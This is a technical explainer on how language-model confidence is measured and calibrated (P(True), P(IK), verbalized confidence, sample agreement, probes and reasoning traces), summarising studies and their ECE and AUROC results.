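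Verbalized confidence is a number or phrase that the model writes, such as "0.8" or "very likely". Depending on the prompt, it can forecast whether a particular answer is correct or whether the model will answer the question correctly. It needs only the model's text output, so it works with any provider.

### How the numbers fit together

Suppose a model answers the Canberra question with "Canberra" 65% of the time and "Sydney" 35% of the time. It gives Canberra a P(True) of 0.9 and Sydney 0.1. If an application samples one answer, the chance that it is right should be

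P(IK) = 0.65 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.1 = 0.62

A coherent P(IK) is the average of P(True) over the answers the model would give, weighted by how often it gives them. This average depends on how the application picks an answer. If it samples answers, a P(IK) of 0.9 would mean that at least one of the probabilities is wrong. With greedy decoding, the answer is always "Canberra", which has a P(True) of 0.9, so the coherent P(IK) is also 0.9.

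The P(True) figures for different answers can also be checked against each other. Only one city can be the capital, so the figures for Canberra and Sydney shouldn't add up to more than 1. If they were 0.9 and 0.6, we would know that at least one was too high without looking up the answer.

Coherent numbers can still be wrong. If the model gave Canberra 0.1 and Sydney 0.9, a P(IK) of 0.38 would be coherent with those two numbers.

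Semantic confidence in Canberra is 0.65 here and P(True) is 0.9. Both are estimates of the probability that Canberra is right, and both can be calibrated even though they differ. For example, if the top answer has a 0.65 share of the samples on each of 100 questions, it might be right on 65 of them. P(True) might be 0.9 on 60 of those questions, with 54 right, and 0.275 on the other 40, with 11 right. P(True) would then distinguish between questions that have the same semantic confidence.

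### Judging its own answers

Kadavath and colleagues first tried the true-or-false question on answers people had written. They took the right option and one random wrong option from each multiple-choice question in BIG Bench, so half the proposed answers were true. Their largest base model was well calibrated except at probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

They then asked models to judge their own sampled answers to trivia questions, arithmetic problems, GSM8K problems, Python programming tasks and passages with a missing word. This was harder because a model's own wrong answers are ones it was likely to produce, while random wrong options are often silly. Consistent with this, for every model, the answers of smaller models were easier to judge than those of larger ones.

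Calibration depended on the prompt. With six fixed worked examples, the largest model's P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones noticeably but was poorly calibrated. Typical scores were close to 0.5, and almost every arithmetic answer scored above 0.5. (The paper calls this prompt "zero-shot", which usually means a prompt with no examples.) Using 20 examples from the task itself mainly improved calibration and did little to separate right answers from wrong ones better, possibly because such examples show how often answers to that task are right.

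Another change was to show the model five of its own samples before asking whether one of them was correct. In one example, the samples for the third US president are Thomas Jefferson twice and three other names once each, and the model has to judge whether James Monroe is correct. This helped a good deal on tasks with short answers and less on GSM8K and code. The model can partly see how often each answer appears in the list, so some of the gain may come from the same agreement between samples that semantic confidence measures.

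Answers with P(True) above 0.5 were much more likely to be right than answers in general, and the difference grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues take this as a sign that models improve faster at checking answers than at producing them.

### Predicting success before answering

To get P(IK), Kadavath and colleagues trained the model to predict its own results:

1. Sample 30 answers to each question at temperature 1 and grade them.
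2. Add the question to the training data 30 times, labelled with the results. If 20 answers were right, 20 copies say "I know" and 10 say "I don't know".
3. Attach an extra output to the model that gives one number at the end of the question, and train the whole model on these labels with log loss.

Log loss is lowest when the prediction equals the frequency of correct answers, so the target for this question is 0.67. P(IK) is the predicted probability that the model will answer correctly, which it can sometimes do without knowing the answer. For example, Owain Evans pointed out that a model could get a P(IK) of about 0.75 on "Name a composite integer from 1 to 100" by picking numbers at random.

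P(IK) was very well calibrated on new TriviaQA questions when it was trained only on TriviaQA. The table shows the largest model's results on other tasks. "Four tasks" means training on every task in the table except GSM8K.

| Test | AUROC, trained on TriviaQA | Brier score | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
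| Missing word | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

P(IK)'s ranking of questions carried over to new tasks better than its calibration did. On arithmetic, the predictor trained on trivia ranked questions very well but had a poor Brier score. On the missing-word task, almost all its forecasts were too low, and its Brier score of 0.431 was worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 0.5 would get. Training the predictor on four tasks changed its underconfidence on GSM8K to overconfidence. A P(IK) predictor fitted on one kind of question may therefore be poorly calibrated on another.

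P(IK) responded sensibly to context. It was 18% for an obscure question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. It rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article containing the answer, although the predictor had not been trained on such prompts. Good hints for GSM8K problems also raised P(IK). Misleading hints raised it too, but by less.

### Asking for a number

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested whether instruction-tuned models can simply write down a good confidence. They used 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science exam questions, and all 817 from TruthfulQA. These are the ECEs for GPT-3.5:

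| Method | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| P(True), from repeated verdicts | 0.164 | 0.312 | 0.470 |
| Answer and number together | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Answer first, number in a second request | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
| Four guesses, each with a number | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |

The written numbers beat agreement among samples in most cases, and P(True) was the worst method on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. The upward bias of small samples probably doesn't explain the poor result for agreement, since using 20 samples instead of 10 hardly changed it. The written numbers had the same advantage with GPT-4.

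On SciQ, asking for the model's confidence in a second request raised the calibration error from 0.234 to 0.340, while asking for four guesses lowered it from 0.234 to 0.065. Tian and colleagues took the idea of asking for several guesses from psychology research showing that considering alternatives makes people less overconfident.

But confidence scores with lower ECE were not always more informative. On TruthfulQA, asking GPT-3.5 for four guesses instead of one halved its ECE, but a measure of how well its confidence picks out accurate answers fell from 0.545 to 0.455. For Llama 2 70B Chat on TriviaQA, the confidence the model wrote had half the ECE of agreement among sampled answers, but ranked answers worse.

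Phrases can also be well calibrated if the tester converts them to suitable probabilities. When GPT-3.5 chose from expressions such as "almost certain", assigning probabilities based on a survey of 123 people gave an ECE of 0.166 on SciQ. Using the model's measured accuracy for each phrase on other questions reduced the ECE to 0.064.

### Newer models

*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods on 11 models from the Mistral, Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, OLMo 2 and GPT-4o families. The table shows averages over the models for five methods, on SciQ and PopQA, another set of factual questions. The two probes are small classifiers that read the model's internal state, one at the end of the question and the other at the end of the answer.

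| Method | SciQ ECE | SciQ AUROC | PopQA ECE | PopQA AUROC | PopQA sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| String probability | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| P(True) | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.07 |
| Probe after the answer | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| P(IK) probe after the question | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.00 |

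Verbalized confidence did worst on PopQA, where an ECE of 0.61 means the models stated high confidence in answers that were mostly wrong. On SciQ its ECE was 0.15, lower than the 0.234 that Tian and colleagues measured when GPT-3.5 wrote its answer and confidence together. P(True) ranked answers fairly well but was badly calibrated on PopQA.

Sensitivity measures how much more the confidence moves when the meaning of the answer changes than when only the wording does. P(IK) has a sensitivity of 0 because it does not depend on the answer. In the Canberra example, it assigns 0.62 to both cities. That is right on average for a single sampled answer, but it is 0.28 too low for Canberra and 0.52 too high for Sydney.

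Good scores on the standard measures, ECE and AUROC, don't show that a method can tell two answers to the same question apart. Xia and colleagues simulated questions of random difficulty and gave every answer to a question the same confidence, equal to the chance of answering that question correctly. This confidence had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83.

They also reworded the instruction to answer the question in ten ways. Verbalized confidence barely changed, but it also barely changed when the answer did. This test did not vary the wording of the confidence request, which had a large effect on GPT-3.5.

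*Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) tested newer models, including Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS-120B. Having the model judge answers one at a time gave more useful confidence than having it pick the best of several. Confidence quality did not depend systematically on model size or subject difficulty. The paper's main measure, calibration-AUC, reflects how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, so these results do not show that answers scored 0.8 are correct 80% of the time.

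Müller and colleagues tested P(True) on long scientific answers and found the most negative results. Many instruction-tuned and reasoning models gave nearly every answer a score close to 1, and the scores had no meaningful relation to accuracy. The polarization of the models' option probabilities had carried over to "True" and "False". Verbalized confidence clustered on a few high numbers and was slightly better in some reasoning models. These results may differ from those of Xia and colleagues because Xia and colleagues used tasks with short factual answers, or because the measures differed. Scores that all look like 1 on a calibration plot can still rank answers usefully.

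### When the share of right answers changes

Even a P(True) that works well can lose its calibration when the mix of right and wrong answers changes. Suppose it is calibrated on a test where half the proposed answers are right, and consider the answers that score 0.7. The odds that one of them is right are 7 to 3. If the scores of right answers and of wrong answers are distributed as before, the odds change in proportion to the overall odds:

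new odds = old odds × (new ratio of right to wrong) / (old ratio of right to wrong)

On an easy test where 90% of answers are right, the odds that an answer scoring 0.7 is right become 7/3 × 9 = 21, so 95% of such answers are right. On a hard test where 20% of answers are right, the odds become 7/3 × 1/4 = 0.58, so only 37% of answers with that score are right. The score still ranks answers within each test as well as before.

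This matters because testers often build true-or-false sets with equal numbers of each, as Kadavath and colleagues did with BIG Bench, while real answers rarely split evenly. If only the proportion of true answers changes, the correction adds the same amount to the log-odds of every score, so Platt scaling on the log-odds can learn it from a modest number of graded answers.

### Training a correctness predictor

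Rescaling doesn't help when the scores fail to rank answers, so the tester needs a better predictor. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) removed the options from MMLU questions so that models had to write their own answers. Without training, P(True) and verbalized confidence were poorly calibrated on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models, and more accurate models were no better calibrated.

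They then trained predictors on about 20,000 graded answers from a collection of other datasets, in three ways:

- **Probe:** a small network reads the internal state of the unchanged model.
- **LoRA:** adapter weights also let the model's internal state change.
- **LoRA with a prompt:** the model learns to answer a yes-or-no question about whether the answer is correct.

The probe beat the simpler methods on multiple-choice questions, but beating them on written answers required LoRA. Training on about 1,000 graded answers was enough to beat the untrained methods, and gains slowed after about 5,000. A penalty for drifting too far from the original model's predictions cut ECE from 29.9% to 10.8% with almost no effect on AUROC. The predictors also transferred fairly well to new subjects, and their confidence was lower on questions that have no answer.

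A trained predictor may only be learning which questions are hard. To test this, Kapoor and colleagues swapped the model's answers in the training data for wrong ones and kept the original labels, so that only the question carried useful information. The resulting predictor did about as well as the probe but clearly worse than the one trained on real answers. Recognizing hard questions therefore explains much, but not all, of the performance.

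*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) includes two controls that anyone testing a probe could use. One is a classifier that uses only the words and lengths of the question and answer. The other is the model's success rate over 20 samples of each question, which the paper calls P(IK) although it is measured, not predicted. A probe that adds no predictive power to these controls is not detecting anything about the particular answer.

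A probe can also work before the answer is complete. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe that read the model's state 48 tokens into its reasoning predicted with an AUROC of 0.758 whether the eventual answer would be right. Only 45 of the 412 test answers were wrong, so the figure is rough.

### Does the model know more than its samples show?

Asking a model about its answer could reveal knowledge that sampling misses, because the model sees the complete answer when it judges it but has to commit to one token at a time when it writes. For example, Kadavath and colleagues used the variation among sampled answers to predict which programming tasks a model could solve. The method got worse as models grew, because larger models wrote many different correct programs. Grouping the programs by what they do would help but requires running them, whereas a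 model can estimate P(True) from the text of a single program.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also wrote lower confidences on TruthfulQA questions than on ordinary trivia, which suggests that the models had some information about their unreliability on these questions that did not show up as disagreement among samples. Kapoor and colleagues found that agreement among ten samples was well calibrated on written answers but very weak at ranking them.

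The main objection is that the same network writes the answer and judges it. If it has learned that cracking knuckles causes arthritis, it will probably call that answer true. On TruthfulQA, P(True) for GPT-3.5 had an ECE of 0.470, slightly worse than sampled agreement. Semantic entropy also ranked answers better than P(True) in tests by Farquhar and colleagues. In tests by Müller and colleagues, only agreement among answers stayed calibrated.

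There is little evidence for self-knowledge in particular. Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) on two 12-billion-parameter models with different training text. Among trivia questions that only one of the models got right, each model's average P(IK) was only 0.05 to 0.07 higher on the questions it got right than on those the other got right. Kapoor and colleagues found that Mistral 7B, after training, predicted Llama 2 7B's mistakes better than Llama 2 7B did. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trains one model to predict whether another, named in the prompt, will be right, with or without seeing its answer. So a predictor can be useful without information that only the judged model has, and a stronger model may predict better.

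A model's forecasts of its own success would be most valuable on unsolved problems, where they are also hardest to test. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, to estimate its chances of solving 100 open mathematical conjectures and compared the estimates with the results. Such problems have no answer key, and even 100 of them allow only a rough test. If 20 fall in one bin and half of those are solved, the standard error of the success rate is 11 percentage points.

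A tester can use a few hundred ordinary questions that have been graded to check whether P(True) adds information beyond sampling. The tester groups the questions by the top answer's share of the samples, then compares P(True) for right and wrong top answers within each group. If P(True) is as high for the wrong answers as for the right ones, asking the model whether its answer is correct adds no information beyond the samples.

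## What confidence means after a reasoning trace

A reasoning model can reach different answers to the same question, depending on the trace it happens to write. The probability that it ends with answer k is therefore a sum over every possible trace r:

P(k | question) = Σ P(r | question) · P(k | question, r), over all traces r

The probability of semantic class k is a sum over outputs, each split into a reasoning trace and an answer. Each term multiplies the probability that the model produces the trace by the probability that it then gives answer k. There are too many traces to add up, so a tester samples a few and either averages the second probability over them or counts how often the model gives answer k.

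The answer token's probability at the end of one trace is the probability of that answer given that trace. It contains no information about how likely the model was to generate the trace, which is where most of the uncertainty is once the model has finished reasoning.

### Ten traces for one question

Suppose a model writes ten traces for a mathematics problem. Six end with the answer 42, three with 40 and one with 38. Each answer is a single token, and the model gives a probability of 0.99 to whichever one it writes. Across many questions with the same split of answers, the most common answer is right 95% of the time.

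We estimate the model's total probability for 42 by averaging over the traces. Six of them give 42 a probability of 0.99 and the other four give it at most 0.01, so the average is between 0.594 and 0.598, almost the same as the share of 0.6. Both 0.99 and 0.6 are the model's probability for 42, but 0.99 is conditional on a particular trace, while 0.6 is the approximate average over traces.

A confidence could forecast at least four events here:

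| Event | What the forecaster has seen | How often it happens |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt will solve the question | The question | 57% to 58.5% |
| This trace's answer is right | The question, one trace and its answer | 95% if the answer is 42, at most 5% if it is 40 or 38 |
| One of the ten answers, drawn at random, is right | All ten answers, but not which one will be drawn | 57% to 58.5% |
| The plurality answer is right | All ten answers | 95% |

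A random draw gives 42 in 60% of cases, and 42 is right 95% of the time, so a random draw gives a correct 42 in 0.6 × 0.95 = 57% of cases. On the remaining 5% of questions, the right answer may be 40, which a random draw gives 30% of the time. This adds at most 0.05 × 0.3 = 1.5 percentage points, so a random draw is right at most 58.5% of the time.

A confidence of 0.99 is about 0.41 too high as a forecast for the random answer, while 0.6 is at most 0.03 too high. For the plurality answer, 0.6 is 0.35 too low. For a particular trace, 0.99 is 0.04 too high if the trace ended in 42, but at least 0.94 too high if it ended in 40 or 38.

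The plurality answer's share of the sampled answers matches the accuracy of a randomly chosen answer only because the plurality answer is nearly always right. On the Canberra questions, the plurality answer was right only as often as its share implied, and the share was higher than a random answer's accuracy.

On these questions, a single attempt succeeds as often as a random draw from the ten traces, but a forecast made from the question alone can differ from one made after seeing the traces because it uses less information. Suppose half the questions in a test are like this one, with a success rate of about 58%, and on the other half all ten traces agree on the right answer. If the wording doesn't distinguish the two halves, the best forecast before reasoning is about 0.79 for every question. This forecast is calibrated over the whole test, even though it is too high for the first half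 and too low for the second.

The traces may also disagree because the question has more than one reasonable reading. Müller and colleagues list this among the conditions that undermine agreement as a measure of confidence, since the disagreement then comes from the question and not from a miscalibrated model.

### Several attempts at the same question

As the Canberra questions showed, a model's chance of solving a question depends on how many attempts it gets. Programmers use pass@k to mean the probability that at least one of k attempts is right.

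If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The formula needs the right p for each question, not just a p that is calibrated on average. If a model always solves the same half of the questions and never solves the rest, a forecast of 0.5 for every question is calibrated for one attempt. For ten attempts the formula gives 0.999, but the model still solves only half.

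In *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026) measured a similar failure. They predicted each question's chance of success from its text, then applied the formula to ten attempts of at most 512 tokens each. The average prediction was 0.901, but the observed rate was 0.514. After they corrected the single-attempt predictions and allowed the true chance of success to vary among questions with the same prediction, the average prediction was 0.521.

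### Why training doesn't correct the share

Base models often have calibrated semantic confidence when they answer directly. Nakkiran and colleagues expect this calibration to fail on hard problems when the model reasons first, because it usually can't predict its final answer until it has finished reasoning. Their explanation of calibration doesn't apply when the model needs the extra computation of a trace to reach its answer.

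The token-by-token correction described earlier adjusts each token's probability according to how likely the model is to end with the plurality answer after writing that token. In the example, a model could lower its loss by raising the share of 42 from 0.6 towards 0.95. But if every way of starting the trace leads to 42 with probability 0.6, the correction changes nothing at the start, because it multiplies every token's probability by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The correction can only have an effect later, at the steps where some traces go wrong, and there the model would have to recognize which continuations lead away from 42.

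This helps explain a pattern that Nakkiran and colleagues saw when base models reasoned through school mathematics problems. The most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the samples was well below 1.

### Why the answer token is almost certain

By the end of a trace, the model has usually worked out the answer and often written it down, so the final answer is easy to predict. The answer's probability measures how consistent it is with the trace, and a wrong trace can make a wrong answer as predictable as a right one.

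In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) measured when this happens. They cut off finished traces after each sentence, closed the reasoning, asked for the final answer and recorded the probability of the most likely next token. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model on mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science.

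The probability usually jumped in one step. For gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise from a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The researchers call this sentence the commitment boundary. It came after 43% to 68% of the trace for gpt-oss-20b, depending on the dataset, and often after only 13% to 23% for Gemma 4. The probability then stayed high until the end, even though the models often questioned and rechecked their answers. Doubts in the last part of a trace are therefore poor evidence that the model might still change its answer.

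In a second test, the researchers altered some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition problems. The answer stayed the same in 95% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, but in only 61% when they changed 20% of those before it. The comparison isn't quite even, because the model could still read the intact early part in the first case, while the researchers had removed everything after the boundary in the second.

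They also dropped any trace where the model was right without reasoning, or where reasoning raised its confidence in the right answer by less than 0.5. The sample therefore includes only large rises in confidence, though not necessarily sudden ones. The results mostly describe reasoning that helped, so they can't show whether confidence rises as much when the reasoning is wrong.

*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) reports that, in models that answer questions about images, confidence based on answer tokens tended to rise with reasoning whether the answer was right or wrong. In one example, the correct measurement was 2 inches, but the model's confidence in its wrong answer, 3 inches, rose during the trace until it was higher than without reasoning. The paper calls the cause implicit answer conditioning. Length was not the cause, since longer traces went with lower confidence.

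They tested the explanation on 3,900 questions for which the model's trace mentioned its final answer. They replaced every mention with a mask and recomputed the probability of the same answer. The table shows how well that probability ranked right answers above wrong ones, where 0 is no better than random order and 1 is perfect.

| Text before the answer | Ranking score |
|---|---|
| No trace | 0.498 |
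| Full trace | 0.141 |
| Trace with the answer masked | 0.475 |
| Trace with the same number of random tokens masked | 0.210 |

Masking the answer recovered most of the lost information. Accuracy couldn't have changed, because the answer was the same each time. This is strong evidence for the explanation, although it comes from one 8-billion-parameter model and one dataset. A similar test on mathematics was harder to interpret because masking random tokens also did a lot of damage, possibly by removing calculation steps.

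### Training a confidence for each event

A model can also write its confidence as a number and be trained to make that number forecast a chosen event. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models to write one confidence before the trace and another after the answer. The first is a forecast of whether the model will solve the question, like P(IK) but written out. The second is a forecast of whether this particular answer is right.

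CALIBER stands for "Calibration Before and After Reasoning". During training the model makes 32 attempts at each problem, and the two confidences have different targets. If 20 of the 32 answers are right, the target before reasoning is 20/32 = 0.625 on all 32 attempts. The target after reasoning is 1 on the 20 right attempts and 0 on the other 12. Each confidence earns a reward of

1 − (confidence − target)²

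A right answer earns another point, and so does a correctly formatted response. Without the point for a right answer, a model could earn a high reward by giving wrong answers with low confidence.

Finlay and colleagues argue that the confidence before reasoning and the confidence after it each need their own target. The case is stronger for the one after reasoning. Before reasoning, training on the individual results (20 ones and 12 zeros) would lead to the same confidence as training on the group target, because the average squared error is smallest at the mean of the results, 0.625. The group target only removes noise. After the answer, the group target rewards a confidence of 0.625 for right and wrong answers alike, so the model gains nothing by using information from the trace. The individual target rewards it for giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

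In one example, a flu outbreak has infected 196 people after two rounds, and the question asks how many people each person infected per round. The model gave a confidence of 0.8 before reasoning. It then set up the wrong equation, 1 + x + x² = 196, which has no whole-number solution, guessed 14 and lowered its confidence to 0.3. (The correct equation, (1 + x)² = 196, gives 13.) The failed equation gave the model evidence about its answer that it didn't have before reasoning.

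The researchers trained two models, with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters, on 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. They first trained only the confidence that the model writes before reasoning. Their training algorithm compares attempts at the same problem, so if the model writes nearly the same confidence on every attempt, the rewards barely differ and the model learns little.

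The table compares CALIBER with simplified versions of earlier methods on 1,000 similar problems. CALIBER's scores use only the confidence written after the answer.

| Confidence and target | ECE, 7B | AUROC, 7B | ECE, 30B | AUROC, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No target, reward for right answers only | 0.211 | 0.502 | 0.162 | 0.528 |
| Before reasoning, group target | 0.070 | 0.681 | 0.023 | 0.508 |
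| After the answer, individual target | 0.092 | 0.753 | 0.029 | 0.807 |
| After the answer, group target | 0.079 | 0.793 | 0.039 | 0.787 |
| After the answer, average of both targets | 0.059 | 0.780 | 0.027 | 0.811 |
| CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.022 | 0.797 |

CALIBER had the lowest ECE at both sizes, but its lead at 30 billion parameters was tiny. The second row had almost the same ECE at that size with an AUROC of 0.508, which is what a nearly constant confidence would produce. At 7 billion parameters, the group target after the answer ranked answers better than the individual target, probably because much of the ranking comes from separating easy questions from hard ones, and the group target is enough for that.

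The maths results are also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used the same 1,000 problems to choose which version of each model to report. They made no further choices on the other datasets, so those are a fairer test. On graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and TriviaQA, CALIBER had the lowest ECE at both model sizes. On GPQA, the 30-billion-parameter model's ECE was 0.025, compared with 0.090 for the best other method. On SimpleQA, where about 5% of answers were right, CALIBER's ECE was still high, at 0.296 for the smaller model and 0.399 for the larger.

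Finlay and colleagues also swapped the two targets. On the maths problems, the swapped version had slightly lower ECE for the smaller model (0.024 against 0.028) and much higher ECE for the larger one (0.087 against 0.022). On the other three datasets, its ECE was higher at both sizes. This supports matching each confidence to its target, though the test scored only the confidence after the answer, where a mismatch should harm calibration most.

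There is much weaker evidence that confidence before reasoning is calibrated. Finlay and colleagues report no ECE for it, but they do report its averages for right and wrong answers. On SimpleQA, the larger model's average confidence before reasoning was about 0.88, but only about 5% of its answers were right. On GPQA, the average was 0.89 and 58% of answers were right. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so on GPQA it was at least 0.31. The GPQA averages for right and wrong answers were also almost identical, at 0.890 and 0.888, so this confidence didn't help identify which questions the model would get right. On the maths problems, the smaller model's average confidence before reasoning was about 0.75, much closer to its accuracy of 78%.

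### Traces that run out of tokens

All of this assumes that the trace ends with an answer. In practice, a model may reach its output token limit first, so an attempt can be right, wrong or unfinished.

Jiang and colleagues analyse these outcomes with competing-risks methods, which medical statisticians use when patients can die of different causes and some are still alive when the study ends. For any token limit, the probabilities of the three outcomes add up to 1. The researchers collected ten responses per question from each of ten open models on competition mathematics, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. The table shows three of the models, with 13,870 responses each. The last two columns are calculated from the counts.

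| Model | Right | Wrong | Unfinished | Accuracy, finished only | Accuracy, all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 13,496 | 330 | 44 | 97.6% | 97.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 12,235 | 285 | 1,350 | 97.7% | 88.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 10,806 | 3,041 | 23 | 78.0% | 77.9% |

Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 9B are equally accurate when they finish, but with this limit Qwen gives a right answer nine percentage points less often. The researchers had turned off the models' thinking mode, so the outputs were step-by-step solutions rather than long reasoning traces. With thinking on, the same limit would probably cut off more outputs.

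How a calibration test should count an unfinished attempt depends on the event:

- If the event is that the model will solve the question, an unfinished attempt is a failure. The event should include the limit, as in "solves it within 4,096 tokens".
- If the event is that this trace's answer is right, there is no answer to score. The tester leaves the attempt out and reports how many there were.
- If the event is that a randomly drawn attempt is right, an unfinished attempt is a failure, and the share should be out of all attempts.
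- If the event is that the plurality answer is right, the finished answers vote. If no trace finishes, the question stays in the test as unsolved.

Dropping unfinished attempts can make a bad forecast look good. If Qwen3.5 9B gave every question a confidence of 0.98 before reasoning, it would look almost perfectly calibrated on finished responses. Its success rate under the limit would be 88% with unfinished attempts included. An accurate forecast of 0.88 would look underconfident by 0.10 on finished responses.

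The share of agreeing answers has a similar problem. If six traces end in 42, two end in 40 and two don't finish, 42 has 60% of all attempts and 75% of the finished ones. Only the 60% is suitable as a forecast that a random attempt will be right. Either share could serve as the confidence in the plurality answer, as long as the tester chooses one before seeing the results. Counting "unfinished" as an answer in the vote would be a mistake. If four traces ended in 42 and six didn't finish, "unfinished" would win, even though the application could return 42.

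Finlay and colleagues discarded badly formatted responses and those stuck in repetitive loops before computing their scores. This is reasonable for confidence given after the answer. But when confidence is written before reasoning, a response stuck in a loop means the model failed to solve the question.

An unfinished attempt isn't evidence that the model would have been wrong with more tokens. Jiang and colleagues treat its eventual result as unknown, so their estimates apply only up to the token limit. Estimates for a higher limit require new runs, but those for a lower limit don't if the tester saved the length of each response and the limit itself doesn't change how the model writes.

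Some testers avoid unfinished attempts by cutting the trace off and making the model answer immediately, as Müller and colleagues did with Magistral. The model might have abandoned the forced answer a few sentences later. When Scalena and colleagues cut gpt-oss-20b's traces short, they often found confident guesses, with an average probability of 0.69, that differed from the final answer. Testers should therefore report calibration separately for forced answers and for answers the model reached by itself.

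## What experiments find about calibration after reasoning

By the end of a reasoning trace, a model gives its answer token a probability close to 1. Researchers who study calibration after reasoning therefore mostly measure confidence by the agreement among several traces or by a confidence score that the model writes. Results for both measures seem to conflict, partly because researchers use confidence to predict different events.

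### Agreement on mathematics problems

Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each question, tested whether the most common answer was right, and used its share of the responses as the confidence. They let models write out their reasoning only on the two mathematics sets, GSM8K (school problems) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition problems). Software then extracted the final answer from each response.

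Both base and tuned models were poorly calibrated after reasoning. Both were underconfident on GSM8K, but on the competition problems the base models were underconfident and the tuned models were overconfident. The difficulty of the mathematics doesn't explain the result, because the base models were well calibrated when they answered the same questions without reasoning first.

The charts for the Qwen3 family on competition mathematics show how large the errors were.

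| Parameters | Base, short answer | Base, reasoning | Tuned, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.018 | 0.230 | 0.099 |
| 8 billion | 0.017 | 0.203 | 0.126 |
| 14 billion | 0.030 | 0.202 | 0.154 |

Reasoning made the base models' calibration error 7 to 13 times as large. It reduced the tuned models' error, which was around 0.5 when they answered in a sentence, but a tuned model that reasoned was still worse calibrated than a base model that answered directly.

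Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the underconfidence of base models to weak pluralities, where the right answer is the most common one but appears in far fewer than all of the samples. Suppose each trace has a 30% chance of a slip, and different slips lead to different wrong numbers. The right answer then gets about 35 of the 50 samples and almost always wins the vote, so confidence is about 0.7 while accuracy is close to 100%.

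Agreement can also be too high. If the model misreads a problem the same way in 70% of its traces, the share is again 0.7, but the plurality answer is wrong. A share of 0.7 is calibrated only if the questions with that share happen to include about seven with a correct plurality answer for every three like this one. Independent slips may be the main source of error on school problems, and shared mistakes may be more common on competition problems. That would fit the results for tuned models, although Nakkiran and colleagues did not test it.

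A tester can correct consistent underconfidence by fitting a mapping from confidence to accuracy on graded questions. If the plurality answer is right whenever its share is near 0.7, isotonic regression will raise 0.7 to about 1. But a mapping fitted to a tuned model's GSM8K results would also raise its confidence on competition problems, where the model was already overconfident.

Some of the gap may also come from responses that don't end properly, which lower the plurality answer's share if they are counted in the total. The base version of Mistral 7B has no result for competition mathematics with reasoning because it didn't finish within its maximum context length. Testers who see underconfidence in a base model should check how many of its responses lack a usable answer.

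Among the underconfident models, calibration error tended to shrink as accuracy approached 100%, though Nakkiran and colleagues were not sure that the pattern is robust. We would expect this pattern if reasoning traces rarely contain mistakes, because nearly all of them would then reach the right answer. If it is robust, a strong model could look well calibrated on GSM8K simply because the problems are too easy for it.

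### Agreement on long scientific answers

Müller and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about agreement in their second experiment. They tested 12 open-weight models, seven instruction-tuned and five trained to reason. They left out base models, which could not follow the task well enough to write long answers.

The questions came from eight sets, 250 from each. The count in the abstract is seven, probably because two of the sets are parts of ARC. Five are multiple-choice: MMLU, SciQ, GPQA and the easy and hard parts of ARC. The other three have numerical answers: GSM8K, SVAMP (simple arithmetic) and SciBench (university science problems). Responses averaged 286 tokens on SVAMP and 2,403 on GPQA.

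On the multiple-choice sets, the researchers showed the model one option at a time, rather than asking it to pick one, and had it reason about whether that option was correct. Each response ended in a verdict of yes or no, and they sampled ten responses for each of the four options. On the numerical sets, they sampled ten solutions to each problem and extracted the final numbers.

The researchers compared four measures of confidence that a particular response has the right verdict or number, all computed on the same 685,000 responses. The measures were verbalized confidence; P(True); claim-conditioned probability (CCP), multiplied over every token of the response; and answer consistency, the share of the ten responses that reach the same verdict or number.

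They reported that only answer consistency was well calibrated. Verbalized confidence and P(True) clustered at high values. Verbalized confidence was slightly better for OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, especially on GPQA and SciBench.

CCP, a method for single claims, was instead underconfident, because it multiplies token scores, and the product over a long response is close to 0 even if every token is fairly certain. One wrong judgement by the entailment model can also make the score wrong for the whole response.

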